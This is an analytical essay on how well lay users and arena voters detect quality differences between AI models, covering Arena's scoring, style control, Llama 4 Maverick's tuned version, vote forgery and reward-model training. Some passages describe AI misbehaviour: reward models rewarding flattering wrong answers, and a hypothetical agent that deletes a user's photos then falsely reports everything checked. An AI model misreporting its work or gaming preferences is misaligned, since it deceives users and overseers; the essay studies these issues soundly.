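In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set too low a token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who has run such experiments would suspect the budget, but most other readers would believe the false finding. By contrast, when Fable 5.1 put too much information in a chart, a lay reader could have seen the problem as easily as a designer.

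Longer pieces of work give lay readers more chances to notice errors. Suppose a report has 20 requirements, and one model meets each requirement 80% of the time while another does so 65% of the time. If we treat the requirements as independent and split ties evenly, a specialist who spots every failure would favour the better model's report about 86% of the time. A lay reader who spots only a fifth of the failures would still favour it about 65% of the time. No one has measured what share of these failures lay readers spot, but it would be easy to find out by showing them the reports that Epoch AI's staff have already graded.

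Epoch AI's grades may not apply to other kinds of work, because its staff wrote the standards and some of the tasks involve the organisation's own taste in graphics. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks made with 14 specialist partners in fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so which model looks stronger can depend on the specialty.

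### The same problem in machine translation

Translation researchers ran into this problem before chatbots were common. In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers who judged one sentence at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave the translations to professional translators. The professionals had no significant preference for the human version's accuracy when they saw single sentences, but they preferred the human version when they saw whole documents. Someone who sees only one sentence at a time can't notice, for example, that a system has translated a company's name differently in another sentence.

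Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark individual errors in the output of leading translation systems, with the full document in view. Their ranking differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' ratings, and the professionals clearly preferred human translations. Some automatic scoring programs agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd workers did.

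Expertise doesn't explain all of this. Läubli and colleagues used only professional raters, who still needed the whole document to see the difference. Freitag and colleagues changed the method as well as the raters, and having to mark each error forces a person to look for errors. An ordinary user with more context and a checklist might therefore do better than the crowd workers did, though a checklist won't help someone who can't read Chinese notice a missing clause.

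### When experts are wrong and users are right

Specialists have biases too. In the medical study, the physicians who sorted the answers by accuracy knew that an AI had written them. Shekar and colleagues later had other physicians rate the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, and these physicians found no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers significantly lower. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been more accurate than their label implies, so the lay readers who called them valid may have been less mistaken than they seem.

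Users are also the best judges of some qualities, such as whether they can easily understand an answer. The lay readers in the same experiment found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors' (about 4.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.97). This becomes a problem only when readers assume that an answer is correct because it is clear.

Users are also the final judges of style. Every (2026), a media and software company, is building a personal benchmark for each employee because no public test can show whether a model puts commas where that person would. Its head of evaluations, Mike Taylor, ran his own benchmark and concluded that a smaller model could handle much of his daily work. He may well be right, but Every builds these tests from the corrections people already give their chatbots, so they can only check for errors that somebody noticed.

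## How large a difference arena voters register

The experiments described so far each involved at most a few thousand people. Arena, a public site once called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena, collects votes from people who bring their own requests. By November 22, it had counted 9.2 million votes on 427 models for its text leaderboard alone (Arena, 2026). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes Arena as the leaderboard people turn to first to find out which AI systems are the most capable.

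### From a click to a score

A visitor to Arena types any request, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor then votes that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. This blind test measures preference, so votes can split evenly even when voters notice a difference between the answers.

To turn votes on many different pairs into one ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each language model gets one score, and the gap between two scores determines how often one should beat the other:

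P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

A program searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models with equal scores should split the votes evenly. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win 64% of the time, and one that scores 400 points higher should win 91% of the time. Gaps add up, so if A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, A is 200 points above C and should win 76% of the time, even if no visitor has compared the two.

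The Bradley–Terry curve is close enough to Thurstone's that an expected win rate converts to an approximate d′ in the same way as a result from a 2-AFC test:

d′ ≈ √2 · Φ⁻¹(P),

where Φ⁻¹ runs the bell-curve formula backwards. For gaps of up to about 300 points, dividing the gap by 200 gives almost the same answer. So 200 points is a d′ of about 1, and 20 points is a d′ of about 0.1.

Ties make this less exact. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) treats Arena's method as counting a tie as half a win for each model. One of Google's models has 62,675 votes in Arena's full text table and 46,958, about a quarter fewer, in the version Arena fits without ties. Other leading models lose a similar share. If a quarter of votes are ties, a gap of 45 points means that out of 100 votes, the higher-scoring model wins about 44, loses 31 and ties 25. Its expected win rate is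 56% if ties count as half a win, or 59% if they don't count. The corresponding values of d′ are 0.23 and 0.31.

Arena sometimes turns an ordinary chat with a single model into a battle between two, and since May 2026 it has counted votes from these battles too (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). Visitors can skip the vote, and Arena discards the skips, so people who noticed no difference are more likely to be missing from these data.

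In these votes, visitors also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena corrects for both biases. The second may arise because people like a style they are used to, or because a model continues a conversation more smoothly when a related model wrote the earlier part. Neither explanation has much to do with which model is stronger.

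### Llama 3 in two sizes

Bakshi and colleagues analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. One of their examples compares the versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. When visitors chose a winner between the two, they picked the larger model in 64.7% of 7,797 votes.

Since Φ⁻¹(0.647) is 0.377, multiplying by √2 gives a d′ of 0.53. With so many votes, the 95% interval is narrow, about 0.49 to 0.58 if the votes are independent, so visitors as a group clearly preferred the larger model. But a d′ of 0.53 is roughly what a cautious food company would call a small difference, and more than a third of the decisive votes went to the smaller model, which has about a ninth as many parameters.

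The 64.7% leaves out ties. Between models of different sizes from one generation, 43% of votes were ties. If the two Llamas tied at the same rate, then out of 100 votes, 37 went to the larger model, 20 went to the smaller one, and 43 were ties.

Some of the decisive votes were probably guesses, too. In the potato-chip experiments, most people stated a preference between identical samples even when they could decline to. If a quarter of the decisive votes between the Llamas were guesses, the remaining voters must have chosen the larger model about 70% of the time. Battles between two answers from the same model would help estimate the real share of guesses.

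### Votes between related models

The larger Llama beat the smaller one 64.7% of the time, more than the 60.3% expected from their results against the same other models. On Arena's scale, those win rates correspond to gaps of about 105 and 73 points.

Bakshi and colleagues found this pattern throughout the data. They added a multiplier *k* to the Bradley–Terry model, so that

log-odds of winning = k × (difference in scores),

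with *k* fixed at 1 for unrelated models. Two versions of the same model had a *k* of 1.37 (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), two sizes from one generation 1.26, and other models from the same lab 1.12. At a *k* of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%.

Yet votes between versions of the same model were also more often ties, at 44% compared with 35% for unrelated models. The higher share of ties and the more lopsided results among the remaining votes can have the same cause.

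Suppose Ana, who wanted her deposit back, gets letters from two versions of the same model, with the same tone and layout and mostly the same sentences. If both give the right deadline, she will probably call it a tie. If only one does, the deadline is one of the few differences between the letters, so she is more likely to notice it and less likely to choose on tone. With letters from unrelated models, she might prefer the warmer one whatever it says about the deadline.

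In Thurstone's model, this means that the noise in a voter's impressions of the two answers is correlated. If the voter happens to dislike bullet points that day, both answers suffer equally. Let *D* be the average difference in quality between two models, σ the noise in the impression of each answer, and ρ the correlation between the two. The better model then wins with probability

P = Φ(D / (σ√(2(1 − ρ)))).

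The closer ρ gets to 1, the more noise cancels out and the more often the better model wins. If answers from unrelated models are uncorrelated, a *k* of 1.37 corresponds to a ρ of 0.47 for versions of the same model.

Correlated noise can also produce the extra ties. Suppose *D* is 0.3σ and voters call a tie whenever the perceived difference is below a threshold, set so that unrelated models (ρ = 0) tie 35% of the time. The better model then gets 62% of the decisive votes. If ρ rises to 0.47 and nothing else changes, ties increase to 46% and the better model's share of decisive votes increases to 67%.

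Some direct evidence supports this explanation. Bakshi and colleagues also analyzed ratings from 1,396 people who had each seen two to four answers on one screen. After adjusting for the models' general quality, they found a correlation of 0.50 between ratings for versions of the same model, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. Votes were more lopsided between models with more similar wording, and similarity in wording predicted this better than similarity in meaning did.

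The cause is unclear from the Arena data. Each voter may compare similar answers more precisely, or voters may have different tastes and related models may appeal to the same people. These explanations are hard to separate because most visitors judge a given request only once. The result for versions also comes from only 17 pairs of models, and *k* falls from 1.37 to about 1.2 if the analysis includes all ties instead of dropping them. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, *k* for versions was 1.24, with an interval wide enough to include no effect.

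A company can best find out whether users prefer its new version to the old one by comparing the two directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes comparing the versions with other models left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many were collected.

### Everyday chat in November 2026

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) is a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's leaderboards. In the week ending November 22, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first in text with 1,527 points, and GLM-5.3 was 30th with 1,482. This is the 45-point gap from the earlier example, so a visitor comparing the two would favour the top model only slightly more often than chance. Arena adjusts its default text scores for length and formatting, according to LLM Reference's *chatbot arena*, so the gap in the raw votes may differ somewhat.

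In the arena, Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth with 1,511 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503. Artificial Analysis gives Muse Wonder 44 points and Fable 5.2 65 on its Intelligence Index. That 21-point gap is much larger than the nine-point gap between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 that Jin thought he would usually miss.

As far as the labels show, the models' settings explain little of this mismatch. Arena ran both models at their maximum reasoning setting, and Fable 5.2's index score of 65 is also for that setting. If Muse Wonder scored 44 at a lower setting, the two models are somewhat closer in strength than the index suggests.

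Muse Wonder's 8-point lead has a margin of error of about 11, so its expected win rate against Fable 5.2 could be anywhere from 49.6% to 52.7%. That range is too wide to conclude that voters prefer the weaker model, but it rules out a clear preference for Fable 5.2, which would win 50.4% of the time at the end of the range most favourable to it. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released much earlier in the year, also had 1,503 points.

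One likely reason is that the two measures test different kinds of work. Arena presents its text board as showing which model is best at everyday chat, while Artificial Analysis includes 220 knowledge-work tasks in which a model has to produce files. Most everyday requests may be too easy to separate the two models. Visitors may also have missed real differences or had opposite preferences. Specialists could grade a sample of the answers to find out whether there were real differences to notice.

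### The same models building websites

Arena also has a web development leaderboard, where visitors ask for a website or an app. IT之家's summary for the week ending September 6 lists six models that appeared on both the text and web development boards under the same setting. Four of them also appeared on a separate coding board, which seems to use coding requests from the text arena.

| Model | Text | Coding requests | Web development |
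|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,507 | 1,551 | 1,629 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1,504 | – | 1,762 |
| Claude Opus 5 (high) | 1,493 | – | 1,661 |
| Kimi K3 (max) | 1,489 | 1,542 | 1,674 |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | 1,482 | 1,528 | 1,609 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 1,480 | 1,520 | 1,670 |

Scores are comparable only within a column, because Arena fits each board separately. The six models' scores span 27 points in text and 153 in web development.

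Much of the difference comes from Fable 5.1. In text, it scored 3 points below Fable 5, with a margin of error of about 12. In web development, it scored 133 points above Fable 5, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 68% and a d′ of 0.67. Fable 5.1 may win more often than that in direct comparisons there, since the two are versions of the same model. The multipliers that Bakshi and colleagues found would raise the win rate to between 72% and 74%, but they come from text votes on older models.

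A shortage of votes doesn't fully explain the text result. Fable 5.1's text votes grew from 2,906 in early September to 22,408 by late November, when its score was within a point of Fable 5's, give or take about 6 points.

The web development gap may shrink over time, because new models sometimes lose points after their first weeks. GPT-6 Astra fell from 1,797 points in early September to 1,764 in late November, and Fable 5.2 lost 14 points in one week of November. Even if Fable 5.1 lost 33 points relative to Fable 5, the same number Astra lost on the board overall, its expected win rate against Fable 5 would still be 64%.

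Some models score close together even in web development. Fable 5 was 25 points above GLM-5.3 in text and only 20 above it in web development. It had a larger lead over the older GLM-5.2, with 1,654 points to 1,593 when Arena updated the web development board on June 19. That 61-point lead gives an expected win rate of 59%. So Jang was right that websites can reveal a difference between two of Jin's three models, but a visitor comparing one website from each would still have preferred GLM-5.2's about two times in five.

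### Why websites separate some models

Fable 5.1 ran at its maximum reasoning setting. Arena didn't label Fable 5's setting in September, but its November text board lists the model as "High". Extra reasoning may help more with a website than with a chat answer. On the September web development board, Claude Opus 5 scored 1,688 at maximum and 1,661 at high, a gap of 27 points. If the setting made the same difference for Fable, it would explain about a fifth of the 133 points.

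The two boards may also attract different people. Someone who asks for a web app probably knows more about software than the average visitor and may be a better judge of it. But votes on software requests in the text arena don't separate the models much either. On November 22, the top six models were within 11 points of one another on Arena's text board for software and IT services, which had 3.1 million votes. In the September table, the four models with coding scores span 31 points in coding, only slightly more than their 27 in text. Their order is the same on those two boards but different in web development.

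Expertise could still have an effect, because people who ask a chatbot about software may not be programmers. But if knowledgeable voters were the main reason for the large gaps in web development, we would expect larger gaps on the software and coding boards too.

Visible results are a better explanation. Willison, in *WebDev Arena*, describes an early version of the web development arena that ran both models' code and displayed the results side by side. A visitor could see at once that a menu didn't open or a page was blank. In the text arena, a visitor who asks for code typically has to copy it elsewhere to find out whether it works, and most visitors probably don't do this.

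On another Arena board, visitors supply a picture and the models build a website from it. In Arena's table from around late October, the first-place model leads the 29th by 208 points, which gives it an expected win rate of 77% against that model. Visitors can compare each result with the picture, which should make errors even easier to spot.

However, these tasks are also harder. Arena says its web development board includes tasks that require multi-step reasoning and tool use, so models have more chances to fail. Coding requests in the text arena are presumably harder than average too, but they produced only small gaps, which suggests that difficulty alone isn't enough to produce large ones. Still, a short function is much easier to write than a working app. An easy way to test the two explanations would be to have one group judge web projects by reading the code and another judge the same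 projects by using the finished sites.

Voters don't always notice a difference in strength, even when they can see the result. In late November, Fable 5.2 led Claude Opus 5.5 by only 5 points in web development, well within the margin of error. On the same date, it led by 107 points on Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers more than a million sessions in which models work as agents. This contrast fits Mowshowitz's advice to save Fable 5.2 for difficult or long tasks.

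The 107 points don't convert to a win rate, though, because Arena doesn't rank agents by votes alone. It uses signals such as whether people download the files, object to the result or try again. Some of these signals reflect users' reactions, which might show that they noticed a fault a quick vote would miss. But Arena also uses a language model to judge whether the agent's commands failed, so a lead on the index doesn't come only from what users noticed.

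### How the gaps grow over time

The top score on the web development board has risen quickly. It was 1,518 on December 16, 2025, according to LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025), and 1,567 in Arena's table for February 12, 2026. It then reached 1,654 in June, 1,797 in early September and 1,824 in late November.

If these scores were all on the same scale, the best model of November 2026 would beat the best of December 2025 about 85% of the time, a d′ of 1.5. The scores are only roughly comparable, because Arena refits them for each update. Fable 5's score fell from 1,654 to 1,629 between June and September, partly because Arena stopped counting its votes from before July 1. Even if changes in the scale accounted for 100 points of the 306-point gap, the newer model would win about 77% of the time.

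The calculation also assumes that gaps between models add up across a chain of comparisons. Bakshi and colleagues found that they do for unrelated models in the text arena, where head-to-head results were almost exactly as lopsided as predicted from indirect comparisons.

Voters have found progress in everyday chat harder to notice, or care less about it. A year after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the model was still 24th on the text board, about 41 points behind the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon. With that gap, voters comparing the two should favour Gemini 4 Carbon 56% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2.

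Voters in the text arena do register larger gaps. The original GPT-4o, from May 2024, is about 180 points behind the leader, so the leader should win 74% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.9. That gap took two and a half years to build, but GPT-6 Astra entered the web development leaderboard in September 168 points above Fable 5, which was only three months older.

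## What weak discrimination does to leaderboards and preference training

A leaderboard can rank two models correctly even if hardly any voters can tell them apart. Suppose 7% of voters notice which model is stronger and vote for it, while everyone else picks at random. The stronger model then wins 53.5% of decisive votes. With 101 votes, it comes out ahead about 76% of the time. With about 1,650, it almost always does, and its lead has an 80% chance of being statistically significant (in a two-sided test at the 5% level). Arena has tens of thousands of votes on many leading models, so it can rank them correctly even if its voters mostly guess.

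Collecting more votes averages out random choices, but it doesn't correct mistakes that favour the same model. Suppose voters who notice quality raise the stronger model's share 3 percentage points above an even split, but the weaker model gains 5 points because people like its style. The weaker model would then win 52% of votes, however many people vote. After 100,000 votes, the 95% confidence interval would run from 51.7% to 52.3%, so the extra votes would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

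A preference has this effect only if voters share it and one model benefits from it more than the other. Opposite preferences cancel out, and a preference for the answer on the left favors neither model if the site assigns sides at random.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes on French conversations from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Across the 38 models that also had a score on Epoch AI's capability index, the ranking by votes had a correlation of 0.72 with the ranking by capability. So voters as a group can tell stronger models from weaker ones when the models differ widely. But when two models are close in quality, a style advantage that wouldn't overcome a large gap can easily reverse their order.

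In a small arena, noise alone can make the rankings unreliable. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) asked visitors to pick the sloppier of two unlabelled texts. Each of its 18 models had only 142 to 181 recorded games, which implies a standard error of roughly 25 points on Arena's scale. The paper concluded that these results were too noisy to confirm or contradict its other ranking.

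### What voters like besides quality

*Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that founded Arena, measured how much style affected Arena's votes. Length mattered far more than headers, lists or bold text. The study's estimate implies that when two models are equally good, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time. That advantage equals 43 points on Arena's scale, nearly as much as the gap between first and 30th place on the text leaderboard in November 2026.

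The effect of length varies between arenas. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports length coefficients of 0.17 and 0.39 from two rounds of voting, though the true value for the round with the lower estimate could be zero. Arena's coefficient in 2024 was 0.25. In the French votes, a standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by only 8% after Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for other features. Bold text raised them by 11% and a more varied vocabulary by 17%.

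Votes also vary with tone. When Arena used a language model to classify answers by tone, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. The result for negative answers is probably due to some visitors asking a chatbot to insult them. Those visitors wanted a negative tone, so their preference for it shouldn't count as a bias.

Formatting may matter less once people spend longer with a model. In the French data, the advantage of bold text fell from 16% higher odds after a single request to 3% in longer conversations, while the advantage of a varied vocabulary hardly changed. People chose whether to continue, so those who did may already have differed from those who stopped.

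### Style control

Arena tries to remove these effects by adding style to the Bradley–Terry model. If β is a model's score and *z* is the difference in style between the two answers, then

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The coefficient γ measures how much voters favour that style, and a program estimates it together with all the models' scores. For length, *z* is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-word gap count as large between answers of 20 and 40 words, but as almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520. Headers, lists and bold text each have their own *z* and γ.

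Suppose A and B are equally good, A's answer is longer in 80% of their battles, and the longer answer wins 56% of the time. A then wins 0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 44% = 53.6% of the votes, a lead of about 25 rating points. Each model wins equally often when its answer is the longer one, so the regression attributes the whole lead to length and gives the two models equal scores. If A's answers were always longer, these battles alone could not separate the effect of length from a difference in quality, and the regression would have to estimate γ from battles between other models.

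When LMSYS first applied style control in August 2024, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Arena has used style control by default since May 2025.

The adjustment can remove credit for real quality along with the bias. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and may also make it more likely to be correct. Voters who prefer such answers are responding partly to quality, but the regression attributes part of their preference to length.

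Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that style control brings a ranking closer to capability. Adjusting for formatting changed the correlation with Epoch AI's index from 0.72 to 0.70, which could easily be chance. Adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.64. On all seven capability measures with enough matching models, the ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less well than the raw one, though no difference was clearly significant.

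These averages may hide some good corrections. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the style-controlled ranking more believable, but the comparison couldn't test whether these changes were improvements because neither model had a matching score on Epoch AI's index.

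Style control also can't correct for errors that voters miss. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes style control as estimating what people would prefer if every model wrote in the same style. If Ana's two letters to her landlord had been equally warm and long, she still wouldn't have known which deadline was right. Removing the five-point style advantage from the earlier example leaves the stronger model with 53% of votes only because some voters noticed its quality, and if none had, the two models would have tied.

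### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and promoted the high arena ranking of one of them, Maverick. The ranking belonged to an "experimental chat version" that differed from the downloadable model. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version was second on the leaderboard, or fifth with style control. The arena's operators then tested the downloadable version, which came 32nd.

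The operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental model "to optimize for human preference", and they published more than 2,000 of its battles. The model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said in a podcast interview that the released model had no such tuning, "so it's further down" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder.

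Style control accounted for only three of the 30 places between the two versions. Part of the remaining gap may come from features style control didn't yet measure, since the experimental version also dropped when Arena adjusted for tone and emoji. The experimental version may also have given more useful answers to arena requests. Specialists could settle this by grading both versions' answers to the same prompts, with the formatting removed.

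### Testing many versions in private

Companies could test several versions of a model on the arena and publish only the score of the one they released. Singh and colleagues report that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. They argue that this practice inflates scores, because the best of many results is partly luck.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes a test in which researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to Arena's leaderboard. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. That is true, but a company that publishes the higher of two such scores still gains a few places by luck.

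The dispute is mostly about the size of this gain. Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. These figures come from a simulation, and *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's objections, points out that they depend entirely on how much the simulated scores were assumed to vary. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

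Arena's figure is easy to check. With 3,000 votes, about a third of them ties, a score has a standard error of about 5 points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions will on average score 2.25 standard errors too high, or 11 to 12 points. This excess also shrinks as the released model collects new votes. Arena promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

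Besides getting lucky, a developer who tests many versions can find one with a higher true score. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 will be about 40 points above the average, and it will keep that lead as new votes come in. Arena considers this harmless because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. I think that is right if the versions differ in how often they are correct. But if they differ mainly in style, the developer is selecting the one whose style wins the most votes, and new voters with the same tastes will prefer it too.

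Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asks for a footnote to each top score with the number of versions the company tested and their results. Readers could then judge how much luck contributed to the score, and large differences between versions of one model might also show how much its style contributed.

### When a few votes decide the order

When models' scores are close, a few votes can change their order, even if every vote is honest. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores. In one set of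 Arena data, removing two votes (0.003% of the total) changed which model ranked first.

This is a worst case, because the researchers chose the two votes whose removal would affect the order most. Losing two random votes would almost never have changed it. The result shows that the top two models were practically tied.

Forged votes are a more serious threat, since an attacker can aim them at a close comparison. In the example with 1,650 votes, the stronger model leads by about 883 to 767, so about 116 forged votes for the weaker model would erase its lead. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) cites a simulation in which 381 rigged votes moved a low-ranked model up four places. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this, because an attacker may recognise a model from its answers.

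Khosravi and Huo propose publishing, with each claim that one model beats another, the number of forged votes the claim can withstand. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on model A in every battle, at odds that would be fair if the models were equal. Their chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 5%, so reaching it is good evidence that A is better. If each bet is a tenth of the gambler's money, one forged vote can multiply it by at most 1.1. The number of forged votes that the claim can withstand is therefore

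log(money/20) / log(1.1), rounded down.

A gambler with about $276,000 could give back the winnings from 100 forged votes and still have $20. The full method combines bets of several sizes, because small bets work better when the models are close in strength and large bets establish an obvious difference sooner.

Khosravi and Huo applied the method to 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. For clearly separated models, it certified that the ordering would hold even if about 1,300 to 2,000 votes were forged. For the closest of the four pairs they charted, the limit was about 200. When they made claims about all pairs at once, which requires stronger evidence for each pair, they could not certify that GPT-4o ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even assuming no votes were forged.

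A certificate only guards against fake or altered votes, though Arena's users could easily have read that ordering as a fact about which model was better. If thousands of honest visitors prefer the weaker model's formatting, its lead will still have a high tolerance for tampering.

### What a reward model learns

Developers use the same mathematics to train language models. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score *r*, so that

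P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B).

They then adjust the language model to write answers that score higher. The choices record which answer people liked, so correctness affects the scores only as far as people noticed it.

Readers in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had more confidence in a right answer than a wrong one about 60% of the time, a difference in *r* of 0.41. Arena visitors chose answers with a very positive tone over neutral ones 64% of the time, a difference of 0.58. If both effects influenced people's choices and added up, people would choose a very positive wrong answer over a neutral right one 54% of the time. A reward model that fitted those choices perfectly would give the wrong answer the higher score.

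This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different tasks and the cheerful answers may have been better in other ways. But it shows why weak discrimination is worse for a reward model than ordinary noise. If 30% of people clicked at random, the rewards for correctness and cheerfulness would both shrink, but their order would stay the same, and the developer could compensate by collecting more choices. When people can't check the facts, only the reward for correctness shrinks, because they can still see the tone.

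Training can magnify the imbalance, because manner is easier to change than ability. If a model is right 90% of the time, halving its errors would raise the scores of 5% of its answers by 0.41 each, or 0.02 on average across all answers. A cheerful tone could add 0.58 to every neutral answer, about 28 times as much. Changing the tone would still be the easiest way to raise the score in practice, though the gain would be smaller because people tire of cheerfulness and developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from where it started.

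Wen and colleagues similarly found that training made a model's wrong answers more convincing, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was too flattering. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of arena data. As the share of arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen to arena scores. The result still suggests that training a model to please one audience may not make it much better at other tasks.

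Preference data can reward substance over manner, as Prolific found in its own data, by about 2.5 to 1. A developer can measure this balance before training by checking how a reward model scores pairs of answers in which the more pleasant one is wrong.

### Is preference the wrong target?

Someone could reply that none of this is a mistake. Arena and Compar:IA are both designed to measure what people prefer, and people are entitled to prefer a friendly answer with clear headings. If two chatbots give the same correct recipe, the version that is easier to follow while cooking is better. For a condolence note, tone matters most, and the sender's judgment counts for more than any benchmark score.

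This is a good defence of votes about taste, but it doesn't cover Ana, who chose the letter with the wrong deadline and would have chosen differently if she had known. An arena could separate the two kinds of vote by showing some voters the errors a specialist found in each answer and letting them vote again. If a voter changed their vote, the first one would be a mistake by their own standards.

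Asking an expert whether they agree with a vote doesn't show whether the voter made a mistake or just had different taste. Surge AI looked at 500 arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company sells human-rated data, so it benefits if free votes look unreliable. But even if its judgments were all sound, some of the disagreements could be about taste.

If tastes differ enough, no single ranking describes what users prefer. Roongta and colleagues cite an analysis of 115 arena voters in which each person's own ranking had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall one. But calculating the scores another way gave 0.43, and a ranking based on one person's votes is very noisy, so people probably disagree less than the lower figure suggests.

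### Better votes

One remedy is to ask people who are more likely to notice quality. If better quality added 8 points to the stronger model's vote share among experts, instead of 3, and experts liked the weaker model's style as much as everyone else, the stronger model would win 53% of the votes instead of 48%. Huang and colleagues found that rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert judges and carefully written prompts, were much less sensitive to removing votes than Arena's. They think the experts and prompts probably explain this, though larger gaps between the models would also make a ranking more robust.

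Harder prompts can help for the same reason. In LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024), a language model sorted more than a million prompts by criteria such as specificity, domain knowledge and problem-solving. With style control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was fourth on the overall leaderboard that August but tied for first on hard prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes a later leaderboard that uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. But hard prompts help little if voters can't judge the answers, and Arena's small gaps on coding requests suggest that this happens often.

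Reporting ties would stop people from reading too much into noise. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" next to each model's rank, giving the best and worst positions that the margins of error allow. The spread can show that a model in fourth place might really be tenth, but it can't reveal a bias that voters share. In the example where the weaker model wins 52% of votes, about 4,900 votes would usually be enough to give it a statistically significant lead over the stronger one.

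When an answer's results can be checked, it makes more sense to check them than to ask voters. A developer can run the code or have a specialist verify the deadline, discard the answers that fail, and ask ordinary users to choose among the rest. Some errors will get through, especially if a model learns to pass the checks, but users would mostly be choosing between correct answers, where their taste in length, tone and formatting can do little harm.

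## Whether users notice differences in safety

Ana had a chance of catching the wrong deadline in her letter because it was on the page. But suppose she asks an AI agent to tidy the folder with her lease and her photos of the flat. The agent deletes six photos that it takes for duplicates, then reports that it has sorted everything and checked that nothing is missing. The report reads well, so Ana gives it a thumbs-up. She may discover in court that the photos are gone, or never find out.

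Users will probably find differences in safety harder to notice than differences in capability. A model that can't write working code fails often and visibly, but one that occasionally deletes the wrong files may behave well for months. When it does fail, the evidence may be in a log that the user never opens. Some failures, such as flattery, are also pleasant, so users may not recognize them as failures.

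### One harmful answer in a thousand

Suppose one model gives a harmful answer in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and another in 1 of every 10,000. The same calculation, with these rates in place of Jin's one request in twenty, gives the following chances for someone who sends the same requests to both models:

| Conversations with each model | Less safe model has failed | Safer model has failed | Neither has failed |
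|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 89.6% |
| 700 | 50.4% | 6.8% | 46.3% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | 25.9% | 3.7% |

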